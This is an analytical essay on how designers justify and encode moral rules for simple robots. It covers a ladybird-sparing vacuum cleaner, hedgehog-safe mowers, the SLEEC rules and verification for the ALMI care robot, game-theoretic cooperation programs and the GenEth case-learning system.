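Defining a machine's role greatly reduces what its designer has to consider. The designer of a reminder robot needs to work out what good reminding involves, without settling what makes a good life. But a role's purpose may provide few moral rules. The purpose of cleaning floors, for example, doesn't require a vacuum cleaner to spare a beetle. A rule protecting beetles would have to come from people's expectations about how a machine should behave while it cleans, and most people have probably never formed any expectations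 about beetles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a role's norms to negotiate them, and don't claim that the role itself settles them. Justifying norms by role therefore still depends on agreement, though about a much smaller subject. They argue that people with different values will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. This seems plausible for a mower, since two neighbours can agree to keep evenings quiet without agreeing about why quiet matters.

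A robot can perform its role well even if the role is unjust. Suppose a nursing home puts its residents to bed at seven because this suits the staff, and everyone has come to expect it. A robot that reminds the residents at a quarter to seven performs its role well. The residents may not complain, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to what is available, and that many social norms are oppressive. They therefore favour standards that can be justified to each person affected on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Such standards would probably rule out the seven o'clock bedtime. But this idea of justification is central to a contractualist moral theory, so a designer who relies on it has taken a side in the dispute she hoped to avoid.

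### Law and professional codes

Traffic rules are perhaps the best example of a ready-made restricted theory. They apply only to road users, and many of them concern things that sensors can detect, such as speed and red lights. Drivers already expect everyone to follow them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the rules of the road as an example of norms suited to a particular system, the self-driving car. Rules made through a democratic process also have some legitimacy, which is one reason Levine and colleagues suggest using such rules in AI systems.

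Product safety law can similarly justify rules for a mower. It generally requires manufacturers to guard against injuries from foreseeable use, which is a good reason to stop the blades when somebody lifts the machine. A designer of the reminder robot could draw on nursing codes, which commonly require nurses to keep patients' information confidential and respect patients' decisions.

Legislators and professional bodies write rules for people, who can interpret what they read. Levine and colleagues discuss a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car bringing medical staff to an emergency may be allowed in, while an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend may not. A simple machine that checked the type of vehicle would get both cases wrong. Professional codes require even more judgement, for instance about when a danger to the patient justifies telling her family. The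 designer can copy the parts that a robot can carry out, such as recording every refused dose, but she has to write her own rules to replace the rest, and the profession has not approved those rules.

Following a rule to the letter can also be dangerous. In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) describes a type of driver he calls the Righteous, who enters a junction on a green light even though he sees another car coming from the side. The light gives him priority, but a good driver would brake.

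Many questions have no answer in law. Few legislatures have considered how to treat a beetle on a carpet, for example, and those that have may have left the decision to people's consciences. That can work for people, but a robot vacuum cleaner has no conscience, so its designer must find the rule elsewhere.

Unjust laws are a more serious problem. If a law required household robots to report any lodger without the right papers, a human cleaner could pretend not to have noticed one, but the robots would report every such lodger they detected. People who apply a bad law often use their discretion to soften it. A simple machine has no discretion, so its manufacturer would have to decide whether to build the reporting function or withdraw the product. The manufacturer has a reason to comply, since breaking the law has bad consequences and people generally benefit from living under common rules,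 but that isn't enough to make the reporting right.

### The owner's own morality

The rules for a household robot may not need the agreement of anyone outside the household. In *LADYBIRD*, the paper on his insect-sparing vacuum cleaner, Bendel (2017) says that in many situations in the house and garden, only the morality of the residents and owners counts. He rejects the claim that moral machines need a "global ethics" and must fail without one. The vacuum cleaner does what its owner would do, which is why she bought it.

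Bendel suggests that manufacturers could sell machines with different moral settings, describe them on labels and modify them on request, so customers wouldn't have to share his assumptions. He compares this to the market for fair-trade and organic products. His own machine makes an exception for spiders because some people use a vacuum cleaner specifically to get rid of them, although he admits that this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly machine.

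Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a good liberal argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They suggest that a household robot may properly reflect its user's moral outlook, and that imposing the average opinion of many users would violate that user's autonomy. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who held that some decisions belong to individuals, whatever everybody else prefers.

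Sen also showed that this freedom can conflict with the very mild requirement that society should prefer one outcome to another if everyone does. Suppose a manufacturer offers two neighbours a single trial copy of its spider-sparing software. Anna hates spiders. She would most like nobody to have the software, but would rather use it herself than let Ben fill the flat next door with spiders. Ben loves spiders. He would most like Anna to have the software, because it might make her more tolerant, but would rather use it himself than have it go unused.

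If Anna and Ben each decide about their own flat, Anna turns the software down and Ben takes it, though both would have preferred Anna to have it instead. Letting owners decide means ignoring some of what people want for one another's homes. That is surely sensible here, but it is a moral judgement about which wishes should count.

The argument from ownership is weaker when other people or animals bear the consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let people run systems that serve their personal goals where the effects on others are minimal. A vacuum cleaner working in an empty flat mostly meets this condition, but a mower may injure the neighbour's escaped guinea pig, and the mower's owner can't consent on the neighbour's behalf. Bendel mentions residents and owners together, but they may disagree, as when the child's pet beetle is on her father's carpet. The nursing home presumably owns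 the reminder robot, so following the owner's morality could mean following the management's views about Mrs Novak's tablets.

The beetle's case is harder, since philosophers disagree about whether it has interests. If it does, owning the carpet gives nobody authority over those interests. The comparison with fair trade then counts against Bendel's argument, because buying ordinary coffee affects the farmers as well as the buyer. Shops sell both ordinary and fair-trade coffee because customers will pay for them, which doesn't show that both are acceptable. Bendel's argument may justify letting owners choose among permissible settings, but somebody else has to determine which ones are permissible.

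### Rules that succeed against other rules

A moral rule might not need anyone's authority if machines that followed it did better than machines that didn't. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) pursued this idea by building programs that compete in simple games. The moral programs did better than the amoral ones.

The best-known of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Imagine that robots from two firms share a charging station. Each can cooperate by leaving as soon as it has enough power, or defect by staying to charge fully. Philipps uses these payoffs in his discussion of Danielson:

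| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A robot gets one more by defecting, whatever the other robot does. Two robots that reason this way get 1 each, though they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

If the robots meet repeatedly, cooperation can pay because it earns cooperation later. Danielson considered this to be mere self-interest, so he looked for moral behaviour in a single round. To make it possible, he let each program read the other's strategy before moving. The philosopher David Gauthier had already proposed a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return. Danielson's own candidate was the reciprocal cooperator, which also exploits programs that would cooperate no matter what.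 Using Philipps's payoffs, one round against each type of program, including a copy of itself, would give each program these scores:

| Program | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

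Both constrained programs beat the one that always defects, even though they are only a few lines long and do not understand morality. Such rules could be useful between machines that have to share a lift or a charging station.

The result assumes a lot about the other players. There must be enough of them that cooperate conditionally, since a lone conditional cooperator among defectors gets 1 per round, exactly what they get. The players must also be able to read each other's strategies. Suppose that conditional cooperators recognise one another but mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability e. If a large population contains only these two types, paired at random, the conditional cooperators do better only when their share of the population is above:

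e / (1 − e)

With an error rate of one in ten, cooperative agents do better than uncooperative ones only if they make up more than a ninth of the population. With one in three, they must make up more than half, and with one in two they can never do better. A robot that pretended to be cooperative would raise the error rate.

A bigger worry is that the reciprocal cooperator wins because it takes advantage of the program that always cooperates. Philipps compares the reciprocal cooperator to a merchant who charges a fair price only if the customer bargains, and reports that Gauthier called the program a "moral monster". Danielson replied that defectors live on unconditional cooperators, so a society that supports unconditional cooperators also supports defectors. In an example that Philipps takes from Gauthier, a farmer kills all his rabbits to starve the foxes. Philipps objects that, applied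 to real people, this means getting rid of the weak so that nobody can prey on them. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

His objection is especially strong for household machines. The beetle can't reward the vacuum cleaner for going round it, and Mrs Novak can't do much to a robot that pesters her. Both resemble the players in the game that always cooperate, which the most successful program exploits. The rules are mainly meant to protect those who can't retaliate, so a program's success among players who can doesn't justify them.

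The winning behaviour also depends on the game. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. Philipps notes that a bully, who is tough with soft players and gives way to tough ones, does well in this game. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor are in a similar position, so if success justified rules, it would justify bullying there.

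Danielson later described the limits of this work in an encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*. He writes that early researchers, including himself in his book, expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible according to game theory, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated game, infinitely many strategies are stable once enough players use them, so stability can't determine which one to adopt. He also accepts the common criticism that simulations contain assumptions that are hard to identify and criticise.

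### Counting people's views

The designer could try to avoid relying on any one authority by asking many people and combining their answers. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice, because somebody still has to decide who has a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them.

Suppose a nursing home asks 15 people what the reminder robot should do when a resident refuses a tablet. In this invented example, their rankings are:

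| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 residents | Accept the refusal | Ask again | Call a nurse |
| 5 relatives | Call a nurse | Ask again | Accept the refusal |
| 4 nurses | Ask again | Call a nurse | Accept the refusal |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the robot accepts the refusal. If the home drops the option with the fewest first choices and holds a run-off, the nurses' votes go to calling a nurse, which wins by nine to six. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, asking again wins with 19 points, against 14 for calling a nurse and 12 for accepting. The same opinions therefore support three different rules. Who votes also matters, because without the relatives the run-off would favour accepting the refusal by six to four.

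The home has no perfect procedure to use instead. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must as well. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may always get their way. A designer has to give up at least one of these conditions, and Baum and Slavkovik think the choice should depend on the decision being made.

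The wording of the question can matter as much as how the answers are counted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, even if they would also say copyright holders deserve a veto. Similarly, relatives may say they would feel safer if the robot always called a nurse, without believing that it should. Developers can also adopt a counting method without noticing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the usual way of training chatbots on many people's ratings is equivalent to a points system like the one above, known as the Borda count.

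Perhaps some of the 15 people shouldn't have a vote. The tablet is Mrs Novak's, and on Sen's view the decision could be hers even if the other 14 disagreed. Baum and Slavkovik would also allow special authority to come from a role, such as a doctor's. The home can't find out by voting whether Mrs Novak or her doctor has such authority, because it would first have to decide who may vote on that.

Baum and Slavkovik want the assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision, but they don't conclude that designers should stop asking people. Such openness is easier with a simple machine because it has few rules. The manufacturer can publish each rule along with whom it consulted, what it asked and how it combined the answers. A resident who dislikes the rule can then object to any of these.

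## Writing rules for a vacuum cleaner and a care robot

A designer who decides that a vacuum cleaner should spare a beetle, or that an old woman may refuse a care robot's help, has to turn that decision into instructions the machine can carry out. Oliver Bendel did this for a vacuum cleaner with a decision tree. Researchers at York, Toronto and Montréal developed a longer procedure for care robots. In both projects, the hardest part is writing the conditions, because a machine can respond only to what it can sense.

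### A decision tree for ladybirds

A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. Bendel recommends that the designer start by picking a single task and an aim, such as saving small animals. She then lists the actions the machine could end up taking before writing the questions that lead to them. Each question should have a clear answer that the machine's equipment can supply, and 10 to 20 questions are about as many as fit on a screen.

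In an annotated tree, the designer also records her reasons for the questions. Bendel requires moral reasons and allows others, such as cost or safe operation. The machine never uses these notes. They are for the programmer, and Bendel suggests manufacturers could also print them in the manual.

The tree for his insect-sparing vacuum cleaner, LADYBIRD, runs roughly like this (the pairing of reasons with questions is a reconstruction from his discussion):

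| Question | Sensing needed | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything in the way? | Camera or ultrasound | If not, keep vacuuming | Economic: the machine is there to clean |
| Is it an animal? | Motion sensor, image recognition | If not, go to the last question | Moral: many people think it wrong to hurt animals |
| Could the machine suck it up? | An estimate of size | If not, no need to shut down | Safety: a cat doesn't fit |
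| Is it a kind to spare? | Colour, pattern and image recognition | If so, stop and perhaps tell the owner | Moral: ladybirds are harmless and useful |
| If it is an object, does it matter? | Image recognition | If so, stop | Economic: it could be jewellery or money |

The first question is easy, since most robot vacuum cleaners already detect obstacles. The second is harder, because a motion sensor picks up a walking beetle, but a frightened beetle may keep still and go undetected.

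Bendel proposes three tests for recognising a ladybird. A colour sensor looks for red or yellow, a pattern test measures the spots and the distances between them, and image recognition examines the whole animal. He wants the machine to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

How it combines them matters a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that each test recognises 90% of ladybirds and wrongly accepts 10% of other small things, and that the tests make their mistakes independently:

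| The machine stops if | Ladybirds spared | Needless stops for other things |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests agree | 73% | 0.1% |
| At least two agree | 97% | 3% |
| Any one is positive | 99.9% | 27% |

The moral rule is the same in every row, but a quarter of the ladybirds die in the first row and almost none in the last. The real tests wouldn't be independent, because some ladybirds are black with red spots and might fail both the colour test and the pattern test.

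Most of the moral judgement is in the fourth question, and people disagree about it, as they might about Bendel's exemption for spiders. Bendel (2019) recalls in *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* that a woman at one event objected to ladybirds too, describing them as little monsters that overrun and destroy the world. He grants that some species can threaten plants and other animals, but says that his project is about the principle. A designer who took the objection seriously would need a camera that could distinguish between ladybird species.

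A different machine may also treat the same insect differently. Bendel drew a second decision tree for a self-driving car that brakes for people and for larger or rarer animals. The tree exempts insects and molluscs, because a car that braked for every insect would hardly get anywhere. That exemption seems right. The tree covers only what is worth interrupting for a ladybird, not the ladybird's value in general.

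LADYBIRD began as a design study in 2014, and the annotated tree followed. In 2017 three of Bendel's students adapted the tree, wrote its rules in Java and built a small mobile robot from ready-made modules. The robot could recognise ladybirds, or objects like them, and stopped working when one was present. Other features were only suggested, such as scaring some animals away or collecting ladybirds in a separate container for the owner to release, although collecting them could cause injury. Bendel also suggests a button or menu that would let owners change how the machine treats particular animals.

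The prototype is good evidence that a cheap machine can run rules like these, but much weaker evidence that a vacuum cleaner would spare ladybirds in an ordinary home, where the carpet may have red dots that resemble them.

### Mowers and hedgehogs

A robot mower poses a similar problem because its blade can injure larger animals, such as hedgehogs. Between June 2019 and January 2020, four more of Bendel's students built a prototype mower called HAPPY HEDGEHOG. The blog post *Robots that Spare Animals* says that the mower detects warm objects with a thermal camera, examines them with image recognition, using a lamp at night, and stops if it finds a hedgehog. The students trained it on hundreds of photographs, and the post says that it identifies hedgehogs quite accurately.

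The two-step mower combines the methods compared earlier. It detects warm objects with a thermal camera, then uses image recognition to decide whether to stop for them. The only benefit of the second step is fewer needless stops. If the thermal camera misses a hedgehog, the image recognition never examines it, and if the image recognition mistakes a warm hedgehog for a stone, the mower drives on. So with the same thermal camera, the two-step mower will hit at least as many hedgehogs as one that stops for everything warm. It may still be the better product, since an owner whose mower keeps stopping for stones will probably switch the feature off.

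The mowers people buy have mostly detected obstacles by bumping into them. Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs of four weight classes, placed in three positions. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected the young ones that weighed under 200 grams. Some models did severe damage and others consistently did none. Those with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive tended to be safer.

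The same group published a second round of tests in 2024, with 19 mower models. A mower detected a hedgehog without touching it only once. Some models again did no harm, but this time the technical features the researchers compared made no clear difference, so a buyer can't safely judge a mower by its list of parts. The researchers used the results to design a standard safety test for any model.

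These tests complicate the case for moral rules in mowers. A mower that did the hedgehogs no damage was built in a way that kept the blade away from them. It didn't recognise them or follow any rule about animals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would recommend this approach, and it may well save more hedgehogs than image recognition, since it also works when the camera is dirty. But although manufacturers have long designed mowers to protect feet, somebody still has to decide that hedgehogs are worth testing for.

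Cologne and several other German cities have since banned robot mowers from running at night, when hedgehogs are active. A mower can follow this rule without recognizing hedgehogs, because it needs only a clock, which every mower has. However, the ban doesn't protect a sick hedgehog that is out during the day, and it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### From capabilities to rules

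A decision tree suits a vacuum cleaner because every path through it ends in one action. If two considerations compete, the order of the questions determines which takes priority. A care robot is harder to describe with a tree because its user may fall, the smoke alarm may go off and dinner may be due, in any order, and each event requires a response within a certain time. Engineers therefore tend to write a separate rule for each event, and these rules can conflict.

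*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to write such rules, called SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to checking the rules, building the robot and verifying it. The example is ALMI, a prototype robot with wheels and an arm that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. ALMI's developers and a Spanish Alzheimer's centre chose two jobs for it: helping the user cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

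The first stage is a list of capabilities. Some are events, such as a smoke alarm or a call to emergency support. Others are measures the robot can check when needed, such as whether the user is busy. Capabilities can also raise moral questions. A camera that can recognise a fall can also film the user undressed, and a robot that can tell when someone is ill should have a way to fetch help.

The designers then choose principles. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, which are to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, avoid harm, do good, improve oneself and be just. They add other principles, including autonomy and privacy, from law, professional codes and the customs of the people involved. Like Ross, they give the principles no fixed ranking. Ethicists, lawyers, carers, engineers and users judge together which matters most in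 a particular situation.

This lets them avoid choosing a complete moral theory. They don't object if a utilitarian derives all seven duties from the duty to do good, since the duties will still be true. The approach is a sensible way to get philosophers of different schools to work together. However, the schools will disagree again as soon as two duties conflict, and a complete theory would have given the group a way to resolve the conflict.

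No robot can sense autonomy or dignity, so the next step is to find a stand-in for each principle that it can sense. Townsend and colleagues call these proxies. In their own example, a robot that helps people get dressed, closed curtains stand in for one part of privacy and the user's agreement stands in for autonomy. Only then do the participants write rules. ALMI has three, which in ordinary English are:

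1. At mealtime, tell the user within ten minutes, unless she is busy, in which case remind her later.
2. If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
3. If someone is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she doesn't assent, in which case don't call for four minutes.

### What assent leaves out

Suppose ALMI's user, Mrs Ortega, slips in the kitchen. The robot asks whether it should call for help and she says no. Respecting her autonomy means, roughly, letting her make the important decisions about her own life. The robot has a single true-or-false measure for this, humanAssents.

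The link between the two is reasonable, because people who make their own decisions can normally refuse help, they usually refuse aloud, and the robot can recognise speech. But each step leaves something out. The measure doesn't record whether Mrs Ortega understood the question, which matters for a robot designed for people with cognitive impairments. It also doesn't show why she refused, just as the reminder robot's records didn't show why Mrs Novak did.

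The measure is also taken afresh after every fall, so it leaves out anything she decided earlier. If she told her daughter last week that the robot should always call after a fall, whatever she says at the time, then obeying her "no" may not respect her autonomy at all. Calinescu and colleagues note a related difficulty: people give consent for days or weeks, while a robot updates its picture of the world many times a second.

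The worst loss is that "not true" doesn't distinguish between Mrs Ortega having refused and being unconscious. In both cases, humanAssents is false, and the third rule bars the call.

Townsend and colleagues say that privacy rules built on proxies capture certain key features of privacy, but not everything that respecting it involves. That is fair, and a robot that asks before calling is surely better than one that never asks. But once a proxy is written into a rule, all later checks test only for the proxy, so a robot that pestered Mrs Ortega until she gave in would get a perfect score on assent.

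Other conditions are vague because they have no sharp boundary. One of the dressing robot's rules depends on whether the user is undressed and whether she is highly distressed, but she can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose treating such conditions as matters of degree. In their example, the user gives each kind of clothing a score between 0 and 1 and sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. A dress scores 1, trousers 0.5, a T-shirt 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. A T-shirt and trousers total 0.9, so she counts as dressed. A T-shirt and socks total only 0.5, and a second pair of socks would not raise that.

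For distress they combine age with heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. This is more flexible than a yes-or-no measure, and it lets users set their own standards of modesty. But the robot still needs a threshold to decide whether to open the curtains, and with a threshold of 1 the woman in the T-shirt and trousers would count as undressed. A raised heart rate can also come from a fever or climbing stairs as easily as from distress.

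### Exceptions to exceptions

Townsend and colleagues call the "unless" clauses in their rules defeaters. They develop one rule at length, starting with the simplest version, in which the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects her autonomy, but someone in the group notices that she may be undressed and the neighbours may see in. So they add that if she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains shut and explains why.

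The participants then check the new rule for new problems. A robot that refuses to open a woman's own curtains may upset her badly, so they add another defeater that has the robot open them if she is highly distressed. At each step they note which principles gain and which lose. The first defeater helps privacy but harms autonomy, and the second does the reverse. Another of their rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone unless the person lives on the third floor or above, presumably on the assumption that no tall building stands across the road.

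The order of the defeaters matters, as one can see from the analysis by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. They translate "A unless B, in which case C" into two ordinary conditionals: if B is false then A, and if B is true then C. When a second "unless" follows, they apply it only inside the first exception. The curtain rule then becomes:

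- asked and dressed: open
- asked, undressed and not highly distressed: leave shut and explain
- asked, undressed and highly distressed: open

If an editor swaps the two defeaters by mistake, the rule reads "open, unless she is highly distressed, in which case open, unless she is undressed, in which case leave shut". Under the same translation, the robot opens the curtains when the woman is calm and undressed, and leaves them shut when she is undressed and highly distressed. Both results are the opposite of what the group wanted, although the rule contains the same phrases.

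Calinescu and colleagues' language works a little differently. If any exception applies, the outermost one decides, so with the swapped rule the calm woman's curtains would stay shut. An English sentence that lawyers and carers agree on may therefore become two different rules, depending on which software interprets it. Assadi and Inverardi think "unless" causes so much trouble that designers should replace it with a chain of "if" and "else". Their version of the curtain rule begins "if the user is dressed" and omits the request, presumably because they take it for granted. Read literally, the rule makes the robot open the curtains whenever the user is dressed, even without a request.

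Troquard and colleagues also argue that the rules need only classical logic, for which reliable software already exists, rather than specialised logics of obligation, which can require a lot of computation. For a machine with a handful of rules, writing the right rule is much harder than applying it.

### When the fire rule meets the fall rule

ALMI's second and third rules each look reasonable alone. Suppose Mrs Ortega falls at minute 0 and doesn't assent to a call, so that the robot may not call for b minutes. At minute s the smoke alarm sounds, and the robot must call by minute s + 2. If the bar is still in force at that deadline, the robot has no permitted moment in which to make the required call. The rules clash whenever:

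s + 2 ≤ b

If the deadline falls later than the bar, the robot can obey both rules by waiting for the bar to end.

Calinescu and colleagues are inconsistent about the length of the bar. Their table of rules gives four minutes, while their discussion of the conflict speaks of three. The difference changes which fires cause a problem:

| Length of bar | Alarms that cause a clash | Longest wait when there is no clash |
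|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | In the first 2 minutes after the fall | Almost 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | In the first minute | Almost 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Only at the moment of the fall | Almost 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | None | 1 minute |

They suggest cutting the bar to one minute, so that an alarm after a fall can no longer cause a clash. But if an alarm sounds a minute and a half before the fall and the robot hasn't called by the time Mrs Ortega falls, the deadline arrives half a minute later, when calling is forbidden. The robot can't know that she is about to fall, so it can avoid this clash only by calling promptly.

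The last column of the table shows a problem that the test for conflicts misses. With a four-minute bar on calling and an alarm just after minute 2, the rules are consistent, but the robot must stand in a smoky kitchen for nearly two minutes before it is allowed to call. No sensible person would accept that. Even with a one-minute bar, the robot may have to wait a minute.

Shortening the bar also has a moral drawback, because it weakens Mrs Ortega's autonomy in every fall to remove a problem that arises only during a fire, and most falls happen without a fire. Before the change, the robot had to wait four minutes after her refusal before it could call, which might be long enough for her to get up and find her glasses. After the change, it has to wait only one minute.

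A better repair would add an exception for fire, so that a smoke alarm lifts the bar at once and the refusal otherwise holds for as long as before. Calinescu and colleagues later say that the finished robot should give the fire rule priority during operation. With that priority, it isn't clear why the bar needs to be so short. A checking program can report that two rules are incompatible, but several changes will make them compatible, and somebody has to compare how those changes would affect people.

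### Redundant, insufficient and over-restrictive rules

Calinescu and colleagues use two kinds of software to look for faults in the rules. One checks the rules in pairs, using possible sequences of events and their timing, to see whether the robot could always obey both. The other translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for a situation that breaks a requirement.

The pairwise method finds conflicts like the one above and redundant rules. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always satisfies it. For example, a rule to call within ten minutes of a fall adds nothing to one that requires a call within four, if both have the same exception. Redundancy does no direct harm, but it can mislead people later. Someone might relax the four-minute rule to eight minutes, notice no fault, and not realise that a colleague had meant ten minutes as a last resort.

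The other two faults concern what the rules are for. A set of rules is insufficient if the robot can obey them all and still do something people wanted to prevent. To test for this, the designers list such behaviours, which they call concerns. One concern about ALMI might be that a person who refused help is still on the floor an hour later and nobody knows. ALMI's three rules don't prevent this, because when the bar ends, the third rule allows the robot to call but no longer requires it to. A robot that went back to the pasta would still obey all three.

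A set of rules is over-restrictive if it stops the robot from doing its job. Checking for this reveals a problem when the user is unconscious. She can't assent, so the original rule bars the call when she needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that the rule bars the call only if she doesn't assent and is responsive. The designers then have to return to the first stage, because the robot now needs to be able to tell whether she is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and use image and speech recognition to look for a reply.

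The revised rule handles the clear cases well. It works less well for someone who has hit her head and mumbles "no" without knowing where she is. She is responsive and hasn't assented, so the robot waits a minute and then has no duty to call.

Such a condition is also easy to lose again. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the finished robot would apply the revised rule, they say that it prevents a call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. They don't mention responsiveness. This is presumably shorthand, but a robot built from that sentence would leave an unconscious woman on the floor, just as it would have under the original rule.

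Both checks work only if somebody has thought of the concern or the purpose. The software can work through far more sequences of events than a committee could, but it won't flag an outcome that no one has specified as bad.

### Verifying the robot

In the last stage, the engineers show that the robot obeys the rules. They build a precise model of its behaviour, and a program searches the model for any sequence of events in which the robot breaks a rule. The program prints any such sequence it finds.

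Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which the team has carelessly told the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients, and two more pass before the user agrees and it calls for help, so the call comes a minute later than the rule allows. The mistake is easy to make because a kitchen assistant should usually finish what it is doing, and a tester who staged falls only while the robot was idle would have missed it. The best argument for the method is that it finds errors of this kind.

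Calinescu and colleagues say that the project should stop if the team can't find a design that passes or the participants can't agree on the rules. Their flow chart includes this outcome, and they count it as a good one, though a company that has already paid for the prototype may disagree.

When the program finds no violation, the engineers have proved that the model follows the rules. Other software can generate the robot's code from the same model, which removes one source of error. The proof still assumes that the robot correctly detects what has happened. The third rule takes effect when the robot detects a person on the floor, so if Mrs Ortega falls behind a closed bathroom door, it never does, and the robot hasn't broken it. If she is lying on the rug doing back exercises, the robot may call an ambulance and would still be following the rule.

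The proof is also no evidence that the rules are good. Suppose a rival robot's only rule about falls is to call within four minutes whatever the user says. Its rules are simpler than ALMI's and don't conflict with the fire rule, and engineers could verify it more easily. It would be the better machine if only the checks mattered, but it would ignore every refusal Mrs Ortega made.

Townsend and colleagues say the rules are legitimate because the people affected were consulted, not because the rules passed the checks. They admit that discussion may expose deeper disagreement instead of resolving it, and that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. They would stop adding exceptions when further work no longer increases anyone's confidence in the rule. This test is practical, but a group's confidence can come from a shared blind spot as well as from careful thought. For example, a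 group might become confident too soon if none of its members had ever lain on a kitchen floor and refused an ambulance.

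## Learning rules from judged cases and predicting consequences

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Nurses may agree that a care robot should call someone when a patient refuses insulin and leave her alone when she refuses a vitamin pill, yet struggle to write down the condition that separates the two cases. One approach is to collect their verdicts and have a program look for a rule that fits them. Another is to have the robot predict how each possible action would affect the people nearby and avoid those with bad outcomes.

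Researchers had demonstrated both methods by 2014, one as a program for ethicists and the other with small robots in a laboratory. The demonstrations are old but simple enough to follow from start to finish.

### Finding a principle that fits the verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that turns ethicists' verdicts on particular cases into a general principle. An ethicist gives the program a situation with two possible actions, says which is better, and names the duties at stake. For each duty, she rates each action with a whole number, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

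Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, somebody is standing in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. The ethicist says the car should take over. The two actions differ on two duties:

| | Respecting the driver's autonomy | Preventing harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Take control | −1 | 1 |
| Leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 |
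| Difference (better action minus worse) | −2 | 2 |

The program uses only the differences. In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to get around an object, and the ethicist says the car should leave him alone. Leaving him alone scores 2 higher on autonomy than the alternative and the same on harm.

A principle is a list of clauses, each setting a minimum for some of the differences between two actions. One action counts as better than another if the differences satisfy at least one clause. The program must find a principle that accepts all of the ethicist's verdicts and rejects the same verdicts with the two actions swapped. It uses inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples and counterexamples. The program starts with a principle so loose that it accepts everything, then tightens it as little as possible.

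With only these two cases, writing the autonomy difference first, it would go like this:

1. The clear-lane case gives a right verdict of (2, 0) and a wrong one of (−2, 0). Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 keeps the first and excludes the second.
2. The pedestrian case adds a right verdict of (−2, 2) and a wrong one of (2, −2). The clause accepts the wrong one, because leaving the driver in control is better for his autonomy. The program therefore also requires a harm difference of at least −1.
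3. The clause now excludes both wrong verdicts, but it also excludes the right verdict about the pedestrian. The program adds a second clause that requires only a harm difference of at least 1.

Anderson and Anderson used six cases and five duties, and the program found five clauses. An action is better if it does better at staying in lane, preventing collisions or preventing harm. It is also better if it does better at keeping to the speed limit, unless it is worse by 2 or more at preventing harm. Under the last clause, an action is acceptable if it isn't worse by 2 or more on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or harm. With these clauses, the car will take over to protect a pedestrian and otherwise leave a competent driver alone.

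This seems sensible, and it lets a driver speed to hospital with a sick passenger. But suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child. Taking control would keep the car in its lane, so it ranks above leaving him alone under the first clause. Another clause reverses that ranking because leaving him alone prevents harm. Anderson and Anderson treat two actions as equally good when each ranks above the other, so the principle would let the car take over and hit the child. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against harm. Anderson and Anderson say that more cases would refine the principle, and one like this would probably fix it, but only if somebody thought to include it.

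Tightening the principle as little as possible also extends some verdicts to much milder cases than the ethicist judged. The ethicist said that the car should take over from a driver who was greatly exceeding the speed limit, which produced a speed difference of 4. The clause requires a difference of only 1, so if mild speeding produces a difference of 2, the car will take over for that as well.

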